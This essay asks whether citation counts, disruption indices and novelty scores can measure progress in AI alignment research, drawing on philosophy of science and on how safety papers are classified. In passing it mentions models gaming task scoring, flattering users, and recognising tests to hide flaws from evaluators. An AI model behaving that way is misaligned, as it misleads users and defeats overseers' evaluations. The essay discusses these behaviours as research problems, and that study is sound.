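# Whether citation-based measures of science can track progress in AI alignment research

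## Alignment research and the measurement of science

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than the people overseeing them, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Metascience is the quantitative study of research. Metascientists count publications and citations, score papers for how unusual or disruptive they are, and use the results to compare journals, universities, countries and disciplines. Governments, companies and philanthropists now put tens of millions of pounds into alignment research, but there is no agreed way to tell whether the field is making progress. Citation data might provide one, and they are cheap and mostly public.

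### What alignment researchers are trying to do

AI companies train language models to follow instructions, and the training usually works. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples of where it fails. Models sometimes write code that games the scoring of a task, even though they understand that the user wanted something else, and they sometimes flatter users when the developer would rather they didn't. Alignment researchers care about both failures, but largely as test cases for a general solution. A method that stopped the gaming but not the flattery would be useful, but the researcher would hesitate to call it real progress on alignment.

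The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines alignment as developing AI that operates according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. It expects today's methods to fall short for future systems. One reason is that these methods are used on models whose behaviour people can still mostly check. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told the news site Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet" (*No, alignment isn't solved*, early 2026).

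Some alignment researchers try to understand the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability). Others look for ways to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, or deliberately build small misaligned models to test which remedies work. There is also a good deal of theory, some of it by economists and mathematicians who came to AI late.

AI companies do a large part of this research in-house. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers like OpenAI are best placed for work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better placed to pursue conceptual ideas that fit no single company's plans. The outsiders include university groups, independent researchers, and nonprofits such as LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

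The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, gives some idea of the demand for alignment research funding. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Sixty projects won grants, and the fund reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute first judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, then sent a shortlist of 101 to expert reviewers. These were judgements about what each project might do, and it is harder to establish afterwards whether a project achieved anything.

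Funders could use an answer to choose their next grants and, more broadly, to help judge when AI systems are safe to deploy. OpenAI says nobody yet knows which approaches will last as models improve. The Anthropic researcher complains in the essay that people in the field cannot tell which approaches are working, so they argue about it or defer to a few senior figures. By default, the researcher adds, the only feedback a project gets is how well other people receive the paper. *Safety timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that good markers of progress would let people compare the state of safety work with the state of AI itself, and so argue about when to deploy a system and when to stop.

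Experts currently disagree about how much progress alignment research has made. Transformer reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a safety job because he thought current strategies were good enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Leike and others replied that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains ahead. All of them are well informed and have access to much the same literature, so an external numerical measure that could show who is right would be useful.

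### From a reference to an arrow

Eugene Garfield created the first citation index for science in 1963. It covered 613 journals and 1.4 million citations (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*), and it grew into the subscription database Web of Science. The publisher Elsevier launched a rival, Scopus, in 2004. OpenAlex, which is free and run by a nonprofit, followed in 2022. All of these are bibliometric databases, which index publications and the references between them.

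*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how another free database records citations. Semantic Scholar collects a paper's PDF from one of more than 50 sources, including publishers, a web crawler and preprint servers (sites where authors post papers before peer review). The source typically supplies the title, authors, venue and date. Software then converts the PDF to plain text, finds the bibliography, and splits each entry into its parts. Another program checks whether the database already holds the same paper under a slightly different title, since authors revise and rename their work. Finally, the software compares each bibliography entry with the titles and authors of papers on file, allowing for small differences, and when it finds a good enough match it records a link from the citing paper to the cited one.

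Metascientists call the resulting network the citation graph. In January 2023 Semantic Scholar's had about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion arrows.

Other databases rely less on PDFs and more on Crossref, a nonprofit where publishers register their articles and deposit the reference lists. Each registered article gets a permanent identifier called a DOI, and a reference that includes the DOI is easy to match to the article it cites. Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025), in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, found that 698 million of the 1.81 billion references in Crossref's April 2025 data (39%) had no DOI. OpenCitations, an open index, leaves out all of these because it accepts only references with a DOI.

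Some of these citations can be recovered by comparing years, then volume and page numbers, and finally titles, but the risk of false matches grows, so whoever builds the graph has to choose how strict to be. *The backbone of science* (2026) counted a citation in its network only if the title and year both matched exactly. This rule keeps out false citations but loses real ones when the year is misprinted. Many works also exist as both a preprint and a journal article, and the two versions have to be reconciled.

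Borrego and Urbano explain that OpenAlex also keeps no record of references to documents it has not indexed, whereas Web of Science and Scopus store them as secondary entries. References to indexed works can be missing too. One article that Borrego and Urbano checked listed nine references, but OpenAlex showed five. Across the database, 64% of records have no references, though OpenAlex's inclusion criteria are loose and it also contains more than a million library guides. The shortfall is smaller for recent research. For the same 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references, against about 725 million each in Web of Science and Scopus.

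Citation databases also contain false citations. Borrego and Urbano cite an investigation of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references deposited with Crossref did not appear in the articles. But missing citations are the bigger worry for alignment research. Alignment researchers publish a good deal of work as blog posts, much of it on the Alignment Forum, a curated public website that opened in 2018. A blog post usually has no DOI, and if a database has no record of the post, citations of that post will be missing, however heavily the citing paper relies on it.

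### Three families of measure

Citation counts measure how many later papers cite a paper. Disruption indices measure how often those later papers cite it without also citing its references, which users of these indices interpret as a sign that the paper displaced earlier work. Novelty scores measure how unusually a paper combines references, words or ideas.

Novelty scores and disruption indices need different data. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) explain in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics* that the usual novelty scores use only a paper's own reference list, so anyone can compute them on the day of publication, while a paper's disruption index can't be computed until other papers cite it. The measures are also meant to capture different things, and a very novel paper can attract almost no attention. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) treats citation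 counts as a measure of scholarly attention and disruption as a measure of whether a paper redirects its field, and keeps novelty separate from both.

### What would make a measure valid

*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) argues that metascientists too often build an index from an intuition and name it after what they hoped to measure, without ever checking that it measures that thing. The paper compares this to using a thermometer to measure humidity.

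Psychologists faced this problem long ago because they could not measure personality directly. A quantity that can only be measured indirectly is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its users take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces two basic checks to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Different measures of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and a measure should not simply track something else (discriminant validity).

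Progress in alignment is a construct in this sense. A citation measure with convergent validity would move with other signs of progress, such as better results when researchers test models for hidden flaws. Discriminant validity, which seems much harder to achieve, would require the measure to stay the same when the only change is that more people have joined the field or that authors write longer reference lists.

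Citations are hard to interpret because authors cite for many reasons. Larrègue and Gingras quote the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, who wrote in 1977 that there was no accepted theory of why scientists cite the papers they do, and they think this is still true. *Applied Evaluative Informetrics* (2017) stresses that even if a reference repays an intellectual debt, as the sociologist Robert Merton held, it acknowledges where a claim came from and not necessarily that the claim is true. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) makes the related point that a disruption index infers relations between ideas from relations between citations, so the index gets noisier as more citations reflect no relation between ideas.

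Language model benchmarks have these problems too. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. When an article defined what its benchmark measured, the definition was contested in nearly half the cases. Alignment benchmarks often relied on contested definitions, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example.

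### Activity, attention, influence and progress

Much of the confusion about citation measures comes from failing to distinguish activity, attention, influence and progress. Activity is the amount of research being done, measured in papers, people or grants. Attention is how many others notice a piece of work, and influence is how much it changes what they do next. Progress in alignment means that people have become better at building AI systems that do what was intended, though philosophers disagree about what scientific progress is in general.

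Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, made an early attempt to map the field by grouping papers linked by citation. The groups they found on robustness, the study of AI systems that work in general but fail in particular circumstances, held almost no papers before 2014 and grew steeply from about 2017. One early paper on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail, had more than 6,000 citations, and Toner and Acharya reasonably infer that it had become the standard reference. These data show a great deal of activity, and at least one paper with a great deal of attention and probably influence. They do not show whether image classifiers had become harder to fool, which researchers would have to test by trying to fool them.

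CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where they did this work, recommends such a pairing. Its *Measuring AI Development* proposes that governments track AI subfields through publication data and add performance benchmarks to see whether fast growth in research is bringing "genuine improvements in performance".

Alignment research can show high activity, attention and influence without making any progress. Suppose a large team releases a test for flattery in language models, along with a dataset and two follow-up papers. Within two years, 500 papers cite it, and a dozen groups change how they train their models to score better on it. Then someone notices that the test rewards a model for contradicting the user, whether or not the user is wrong. The models have learned to be contrary, and they mislead people as often as before. The paper that exposes the mistake may be valuable,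 but it also adds to the flawed test's citation count.

### The question, stated exactly

Suppose an observer computes a citation-based measure of alignment papers every year, and one year it rises or falls. How much, if at all, should this change the observer's view of how close alignment is to being solved?

A rise in citations is evidence of progress in alignment research only if it is more likely when the research is advancing than when it is stuck. In a hypothetical example, an observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Citations have a 90% chance of rising if the field is advancing and an 85% chance if it is stuck, because new money and new researchers push them up either way. Seeing citations rise then moves the observer's belief that the field is advancing from 50% to about 51%. If the chance of a rise in a stuck field were 30% instead, the same observation would move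 that belief to 75%. Anyone using citations to measure progress therefore has to show that they are much less likely to rise when the field is stuck, as well as that they rise when it advances.

Tracking progress in alignment research means comparing the whole field with its own past. Universities, hiring committees and funders choosing between proposals mostly want a ranking of papers, people or research agendas at one moment. Such a ranking can be accurate even when the field makes no progress, since one agenda out of ten will come first even if all ten are stuck. A change that raises every citation count equally leaves a ranking intact but distorts a comparison over time. For example, if a database gets better at matching citations to papers, the whole field appears to advance rapidly. Averaging over thousands of papers removes errors specific to single papers, but not a drift they share.

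Some citation measures help compare papers fairly but cannot track a field's progress. Metascientists often divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, which they call field normalisation. If the field is alignment, the average score for alignment papers is exactly 1 every year, however much progress the research makes. If the field is all of computer science, the alignment average can change, but it measures how often alignment papers are cited relative to other computer science papers, which could rise simply because alignment had become fashionable.

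## What counts as progress when the solution is not yet defined

Comparing alignment research with its own past requires a standard for calling one state of the field better than another. Any such standard is hard to apply to a method that stops models from gaming their tasks (reward hacking) but not from flattering users (sycophancy). In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks imagines an alignment researcher who would need to know how the method worked before deciding whether it was real progress.

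Philosophers of science have four main accounts of progress. Ilkka Niiniluoto explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) that "progress" is a normative word. Calling a step from A to B progress means that B is better than A by some standard, and a history of how the field changed can't supply that standard. He also explains why citation data can't define progress on any of the four accounts. A heavily cited paper has influenced the scientific community, but perhaps in the wrong direction. Judging whether that influence was progress requires examining what the paper claims and which problems it solves.

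### Getting closer to the truth

Karl Popper proposed in 1963 that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Scientists often replace a false theory with a better one that is also false. Finnur Dellsén's survey *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* gives the example of atomic theory. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Thomson discovered that they contain electrons, which he pictured as spread evenly through a positively charged substance. Rutherford then found that most of an atom's mass sits in a nucleus. All three were partly wrong, but few people would prefer Thomson's theory to Rutherford's. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth failed on cases like this because it couldn't rank two false theories.

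Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, defends a repaired version. It starts from a language that can describe every way the world might be. One of these descriptions, C\*, is the complete truth, as far as that language can express it. The truthlikeness of a theory H, written Tr(H, C\*), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the possibilities H allows resemble C\*. Replacing H with H′ is real progress if Tr(H′, C\*) is greater than Tr(H, C\*). Since nobody knows C\*, scientists have to estimate truthlikeness by going through each possibility Cᵢ, weighting it by its probability given the evidence E, and adding up:

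ver(H/E) = Σ P(Cᵢ/E) × Tr(H, Cᵢ)

A change of theory seems progressive when estimated truthlikeness rises, but actual truthlikeness can fall at the same time. Suppose alignment researchers are studying whether reward hacking and sycophancy share a cause, and their evidence makes a shared cause 70% likely. Their old theory posits separate causes, and its truthlikeness is 0.8 if the causes are separate and 0.4 if they are shared. A new theory posits a shared cause, and its truthlikeness is 0.2 if the causes are separate and 0.9 if they are shared. The estimate for the old theory is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and for the new one it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, so adopting the new theory seems like progress. If the causes are in fact separate, the change lowers truthlikeness from 0.8 to 0.2 without the researchers knowing.

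Applying this account to alignment would mean checking successive theories of why models behave as they do against the real reasons. Researchers can do this for a model in which they planted the flaw themselves, but for any other model they have to rely on the estimate.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, doubted that it helps to imagine one full and true account of nature that science is approaching. He preferred to measure progress from what scientists already know. Niiniluoto replies that it is enough to compare two theories with the complete truth in a framework that can express both, so nobody has to measure the distance to a final truth. Dellsén reports a more awkward objection from the philosopher David Miller, that how close a theory is to the truth depends on the choice of language, so the same step can be progress in one vocabulary and regress in another. This is a serious problem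 for alignment researchers, who still disagree about what the word "alignment" covers.

### Solving more problems

Kuhn and Larry Laudan tried to define progress without appealing to truth. Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions about what exists and how to study it, which determines what counts as a problem or a solution. Laudan (1981) argues in *The Philosophy of Progress* that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we don't know how to achieve it and couldn't tell whether we had achieved it or were getting closer. He thinks truth is such a goal but solving problems is not.

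For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if the theory and the starting conditions together entail a description of the facts that posed it. Ptolemy's astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even though the planets do not circle the Earth. The philosopher Noretta Koertge, a critic of Laudan, summarised his scoring system in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*. A theory gains marks for the empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, and loses marks for any anomalies or conceptual problems it creates, such as a contradiction within the theory. Progress is a rise in the total, so a later theory can lose some of its predecessor's successes and still count as progress if it solves more problems overall.

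To use this system in alignment, researchers would need a list of problems with a weight for each. Laudan admits that he has no clear criteria for telling problems apart or for weighing them, and in alignment the amount of progress measured would depend on how researchers did both. For example, reward hacking and sycophancy could be two separate problems or two symptoms of the same one.

Laudan's three conditions are also a problem for alignment as a goal, because many researchers would say they don't know how to achieve it and might not recognise it if they did. Niiniluoto argues in the encyclopedia that the conditions are too strict, and that a goal can be rational without a mechanical test for reaching it, as long as there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it. This leaves open which indicators are reasonable for alignment, and citations are one candidate.

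The best-known objection to the problem-solving account comes from the philosopher Alexander Bird, whom Dellsén cites. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory explaining how would solve a problem for everyone who shared the belief, so the problem-solving account would have to count it as progress even though the belief is false. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake if they all relied on a faulty test for flattery and kept finding better ways to pass it.

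### Accumulating knowledge or understanding

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. To know something, scientists must believe it, it must be true, and they must have good evidence for it. Bird's main example is the physicist René Blondlot, who believed on the basis of very unreliable observations that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. N-rays do not exist, but Bird thinks that even if they did, Blondlot would have been right only by luck and would not have made scientific progress. By the same reasoning, a company that happened to train a perfectly aligned model, without good evidence that it was aligned, would not have made progress in alignment research.

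Nobody can know a false theory, so Bird needs another way to explain progress from Thomson's atom to Rutherford's. He argues that a false theory entails weaker claims that are true, and scientists can know those. Researchers with a mistaken theory of reward hacking might still know that a certain change to training makes it rarer.

In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding*, Dellsén argues that science progresses by increasing understanding rather than knowledge. On his account, scientists make progress when they grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world, even if they lack justification or belief. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, using a theory of heat that was still speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress at once, whereas Bird's account requires enough evidence for the theory first. Conversely,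 if scientists learned that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the local stork population, they would gain knowledge without understanding births or storks any better, so Dellsén wouldn't count it as progress.

Being able to predict something is enough to understand it partially. Dellsén's example is someone who can forecast the weather from a barometer under many conditions but can't explain the weather. An alignment researcher could show this kind of understanding by predicting how a new model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

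He also distinguishes making progress from promoting it. More funding, better instruments, promising hunches and sometimes raw data promote progress, but they aren't progress themselves. This matters for citation measures because researchers cite the datasets and tools they use. A widely used alignment benchmark could collect thousands of citations for helping other people do research, whether or not that research makes progress.

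### One fix, four verdicts

Bird's account is the simplest to apply to the method that stops reward hacking but leaves sycophancy unchanged. If the evidence is good, researchers have learned that the method stops reward hacking in these models, and on this account that is progress. Many other local facts of this kind would also count as progress, even if they never added up to a general solution.

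On the problem-solving account, whether a method counts as progress depends on which problems researchers list. If reward hacking and sycophancy are separate problems, a method that fixes one of them is progress, assuming it creates no new problems. If researchers regard both as symptoms of a deeper fault, that fault remains. A strict reader of Laudan would add that a method isn't a theory, since a fix that works for unknown reasons doesn't explain why models game their tasks.

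Under the truthlikeness account, we can't judge the method without the theory behind it, and the failure on sycophancy may contribute more to progress than the success. If researchers had expected one cause to explain both behaviours, a method that removes only one is evidence against their theory, and giving up that theory could bring them closer to the truth. Dellsén would ask what researchers can now explain or predict. If they can correctly predict which other behaviours the method will stop, they understand models better than before.

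The researcher Marks imagines, who wants to know how the method works, is closest to Dellsén's view of progress. I would not be surprised if a paper reporting a trick and a paper offering an explanation were cited equally often.

The case for counting the fix as progress is stronger if alignment has no general solution. The researcher Fabien Roger, commenting on Marks's essay, suspects that methods for finding flaws in models will develop as a collection of tricks, each covering part of the space. If remedies develop the same way, progress would consist of partial fixes, such as a method that stops only reward hacking.

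### A goal that takes shape during the work

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, studied problems whose goal is unclear at the start. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
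3. The solver can also represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. The same goes for any knowledge the solver might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a budget and a number of rooms, which leaves most of the goal open. When the architect thinks about heating, requirements come up that nobody mentioned at the start, such as coping with the lowest outdoor temperature, and the design must then meet these too. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly clear task, so Simon describes such a problem as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

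Alignment research fits this description. A single paper can have a clear target, such as reducing reward hacking on a set of coding tasks, but the field has no definite test for a solution. The field also lacks Simon's fifth mark, because experiments on today's models only roughly predict how more capable ones will behave. Ryan Greenblatt, who also commented on Marks's essay, worries that the models used for testing will differ too much from the dangerous cases.

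Simon warns that a later stage of design can undo the solution to an earlier subproblem, sometimes without the architect noticing. Counting solved subproblems can therefore overstate how much of a house's design is finished. It can also understate the work done, since much of the effort in solving a problem goes into structuring it. When a paper identifies a requirement that alignment researchers had missed, the remaining task looks longer, although they are better placed than before.

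### Marks and Ngo on metrics

In August 2025 Marks and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated whether alignment researchers should want an agreed measure of progress. Marks's essay compares alignment with other parts of machine learning. Researchers who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and those who work on reinforcement learning try to raise average reward in standard environments. These measures are imperfect, but researchers agree that improving them probably counts as progress. Alignment has no such measure. Marks thinks this causes arguments and deference to senior figures, and makes the field hard to grow because newcomers don't know what to work on.

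Marks proposes a measure for one branch, alignment auditing, in which researchers investigate a model for hidden flaws. Researchers would build tools for AI agents that do the investigating, then check whether the agents find more of the flaws in a standard set of test models. Marks says only that this has the right form for a progress metric. The field would need many more good test models before it could use the measure.

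Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest advances introduce new concepts, and that no number can compare new concepts with old ones. He added that machine learning itself measures progress by rising numbers and has produced little deep explanation of how AI systems think, which is a large part of why alignment is a problem. Alignment researchers should be supplying that explanation, and using a metric would divert them from it.

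Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that researchers sometimes have an insight before they know which problem it solves, and that a paradigm change could make problems chosen in advance the wrong ones. But he said this objection applies to choosing any concrete problem in advance, whether or not its solution can be measured numerically.

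Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Predicting which open questions in biology Darwin's theory would settle was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later advances, because they had no idea which number mattered. Ngo saw each thing Marks complained about as a sign of a healthy field. Newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and researchers should disagree about which approaches are working. He also rejected the idea that a project's main feedback is how other people receive the paper, because scientists get a great deal of feedback from reality and good ones can judge their own work.

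In his last reply, Marks agreed with Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none, and said the same of badly chosen concrete problems. He had meant to defend one metric, which he had reached after long work on auditing, not to urge everyone to invent metrics. He wanted Ngo to say what was wrong with that metric. He thought Ngo had shown that confusion is normal in a young field, but not that reducing it would be bad. He believed a discovery that made it easier to see which approaches were working would be good.

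Marks is more convincing on this last point, because disagreement is useful mainly while the evidence leaves a question open. Ngo's historical argument is still a strong one against using any single number for the whole field. But his examples are scientific revolutions, and a metric does less harm when researchers have correctly identified the problem they are working on. The underlying disagreement is over whether alignment researchers have done that yet, and Marks may be right about auditing even if Ngo is right about alignment as a whole.

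Neither Marks's position nor Ngo's gives much support for using citation counts, which measure how a paper is received. Marks wants a metric because he thinks reception is poor feedback, and Ngo thinks researchers shouldn't be guided by reception at all. Citation counts do have one advantage over a fixed test, since researchers can change which work they cite when their questions change.

### Showing that something will not happen

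Most AI researchers can demonstrate progress by showing that a model does something new. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show what a model will not do, even under pressure, and calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. Following Popper, he treats a safety claim as a conjecture that researchers should try hard to refute. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases, researchers learn more about its safety from the remaining 0.1%.

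Evidence that a model has no flaws builds up slowly. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.1%, at which a widely used model would fail many times a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Navaie points out that the range of possible inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide its flaws, and if deceptive models pass as often as aligned ones, passing does not help to tell them apart.

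Partial progress is also hard to score because it may barely affect whether the whole system is safe. Suppose a system has ten independent flaws, each with a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is about 0.1%. Fixing five flaws raises it to about 3%, fixing nine raises it to 50%, and fixing all ten raises it to 100%. Each fix doubles the chance of avoiding disaster, but an observer who looked only at whether the system was safe would see almost no improvement for most of the work. In reality, nobody knows how many flaws there are, so researchers can't say whether they have fixed five out of ten or five out of a thousand.

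### Partial criteria and changes of paradigm

Without a test for the whole solution, researchers could measure progress by counting smaller achievements, such as ruling out failure modes, refuting approaches, clarifying concepts and confirming predictions. Such a count is useful over the long run only if it still means something after the field's assumptions change.

A list of failure modes goes out of date quickly. Marks expects that test models will have to change with the architecture and training of AI systems, since both affect which tests are informative. The finding that one model did not reward hack on certain tasks stays true, but it may be weak evidence about a model with a different design or training. A new theory might also group the failures differently, so that ten solved items on the old list become part of one unsolved item on the new one. The individual results would still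 hold, but the fraction of the problem solved would have to be recalculated.

Refuting an approach is progress on Bird's account, because researchers who know that a method fails have gained knowledge. On Dellsén's account, it counts more clearly if they also learn why the method fails and can predict which similar methods will fail. But a refutation rests on assumptions that a later paradigm may drop. Laudan thinks it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, although scientists now accept a rather similar one. He separates accepting a theory from pursuing it, and allows scientists to work on ideas that don't yet deserve acceptance. In alignment, a negative result might be a good reason to stop relying on an approach, but not for everyone to stop studying it. Negative results are also easy to miss in citation data, because if a paper persuades people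 to abandon an approach, there may be few later papers on that approach to cite it.

Clarifying a concept counts as progress for Laudan, who gives conceptual problems a permanent place in science. In Marks's essay, for example, an imagined researcher distinguishes a model that has the wrong goals from one that a user has tricked into misbehaving (a jailbreak). The distinction is useful now because the two may need different remedies, but whether it lasts depends on whether later researchers still describe models as having goals. Conceptual clarification is also the easiest of these achievements to fake. Dellsén notes that on the problem-solving account, a field can progress by deciding that an unsolved problem was never a real one. If alignment researchers decided that sycophancy was a matter of product design, they would have one fewer unsolved problem, but models would flatter people as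 much as before.

Confirmed predictions are the most durable evidence of progress. Ngo regards the power to make novel predictions as the nearest thing science has to an objective metric. A prediction about behaviour can also outlast the theory that produced it. Suppose researchers predict that a certain kind of training will make a model lie about its mistakes, and it does. Later researchers can check the result even if they explain it in different terms. They may come to think the prediction was about something unimportant, but it will still have been correct. Predictive success is not enough for alignment, however, because researchers may be able to predict a failure long before they can prevent it.

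## Deciding which papers count as alignment research

To measure a whole field by citations, researchers first need a list of its papers. In older fields, metascientists often start from specialist journals or a database's subject categories, but alignment has neither. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, found that AI safety has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories, and no accepted standard for what belongs in the field.

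Most people who compile lists of papers in this area count AI safety papers. AI safety includes alignment but also topics such as preventing misuse, so even a perfect list of safety papers would be too broad for measuring alignment research. People choose which papers to include by searching for keywords, training a classifier on labelled examples, having a language model read abstracts, or judging why the authors wrote a paper.

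### Searching for keywords

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote Scopus queries for eleven topics, including reward hacking and value alignment. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, but couldn't find a query that worked for some subjects, such as verifiability. Their check estimates the share of retrieved papers that were on topic, but not how many relevant papers the queries missed. The queries also seem to have retrieved papers from outside the field, since 929 had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword and 738 had "genetic algorithms", neither of which features much in alignment research.

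Keyword searches can pick up unrelated papers because the same word can mean different things. "Alignment" can refer to lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a list of 114 safety keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers, but the false-positive rate was 41%.

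They then searched 102,329 conference papers for their safety and ethics keywords, and 11,831 matched. Because so few matched, the false-positive rate on ordinary papers must be well below 41%. A language model screened the matching papers' abstracts and rejected nearly half, leaving 6,442. It kept 98% of the matches from ICLR, a machine learning conference, but only 35% of those from a large archive of language-processing papers. A plain keyword count would therefore overstate the amount of safety and ethics research much more in some parts of AI than in others, and it could rise just because more language-processing papers had entered the data.

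### Training a classifier

ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, as well as alignment with human values. It excludes research agendas and most work on privacy, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. A paper identifying a requirement that alignment researchers had missed might not be counted, although Simon would regard finding such requirements as a large part of the work.

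According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff built the classifier by first reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same definition, but the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. Staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords, and combined the rules' outputs to produce training labels for the model. Some of the rules used the year of publication as a clue, so part of the growth the classifier measures may have been built into its training labels.

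In testing, 73% of the articles the model flagged were about safety (its precision), and it found 80% of the safety articles (its recall). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the model identified about 45,000 safety articles from 2018–2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that safety research grew 312% over the period.

If the test figures held for the whole collection, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would be correctly included and 12,000 wrongly included, and the model would have missed another 8,000. The true total would be about 41,000, so the errors largely cancel out in the count. They would still distort a citation analysis, because each wrongly included paper adds its own citations.

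### Why rare topics are hard to classify

A classifier that sounds accurate can produce a mostly wrong list when the topic is rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 papers are about safety. A classifier with 90% sensitivity catches 1,800 of these 2,000 papers. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000 papers, or 4,900. In total it flags 6,700 papers, or 6.7%, and only about 27% of those are about safety.

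These errors also distort trends. If the true share doubles to 4%, the same classifier flags 3,600 safety papers and 4,800 others, or 8.4% of the total. The flagged share therefore grows by only 25%.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true share. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the analyst assumed 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 0.8%. The correction also doesn't identify which of the flagged papers are wrong, and a citation measure depends on that.

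ETO's classifier flags only about 2% of all AI articles, so it must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary papers than this hypothetical classifier's 5%. Its precision may still be lower than 73% in practice, because the labelled articles included some from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are more common than in AI research generally.

Checking the flagged papers a second time can remove most of those flagged by mistake. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 1,620 safety papers and 245 others from the 6,700 flagged. Precision would rise from 27% to 87%, while the share of safety papers found would fall from 90% to 81%. Roytburg and Miller's second filter works on this principle.

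### Asking a language model

A language model can judge a paper from its abstract without thousands of labelled examples, but someone still has to define the categories. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used DeepSeek models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They call the category definitions their main design decision. They defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They put robustness in narrower systems under reliability and most work on social bias under ethics, whereas ETO would count both as safety.

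The first pass was deliberately inclusive and kept 3,172 possible safety papers. The second assessed how central safety was to each paper and removed those where it was a side note, leaving 2,182. Silva and Oduro also ran a sample through a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 85% of the decisions about centrality, but most candidates pass this test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person reviewed 34 disagreements and found that the main model was right in 29. That is reassuring, but this review can't find papers that both models got wrong.

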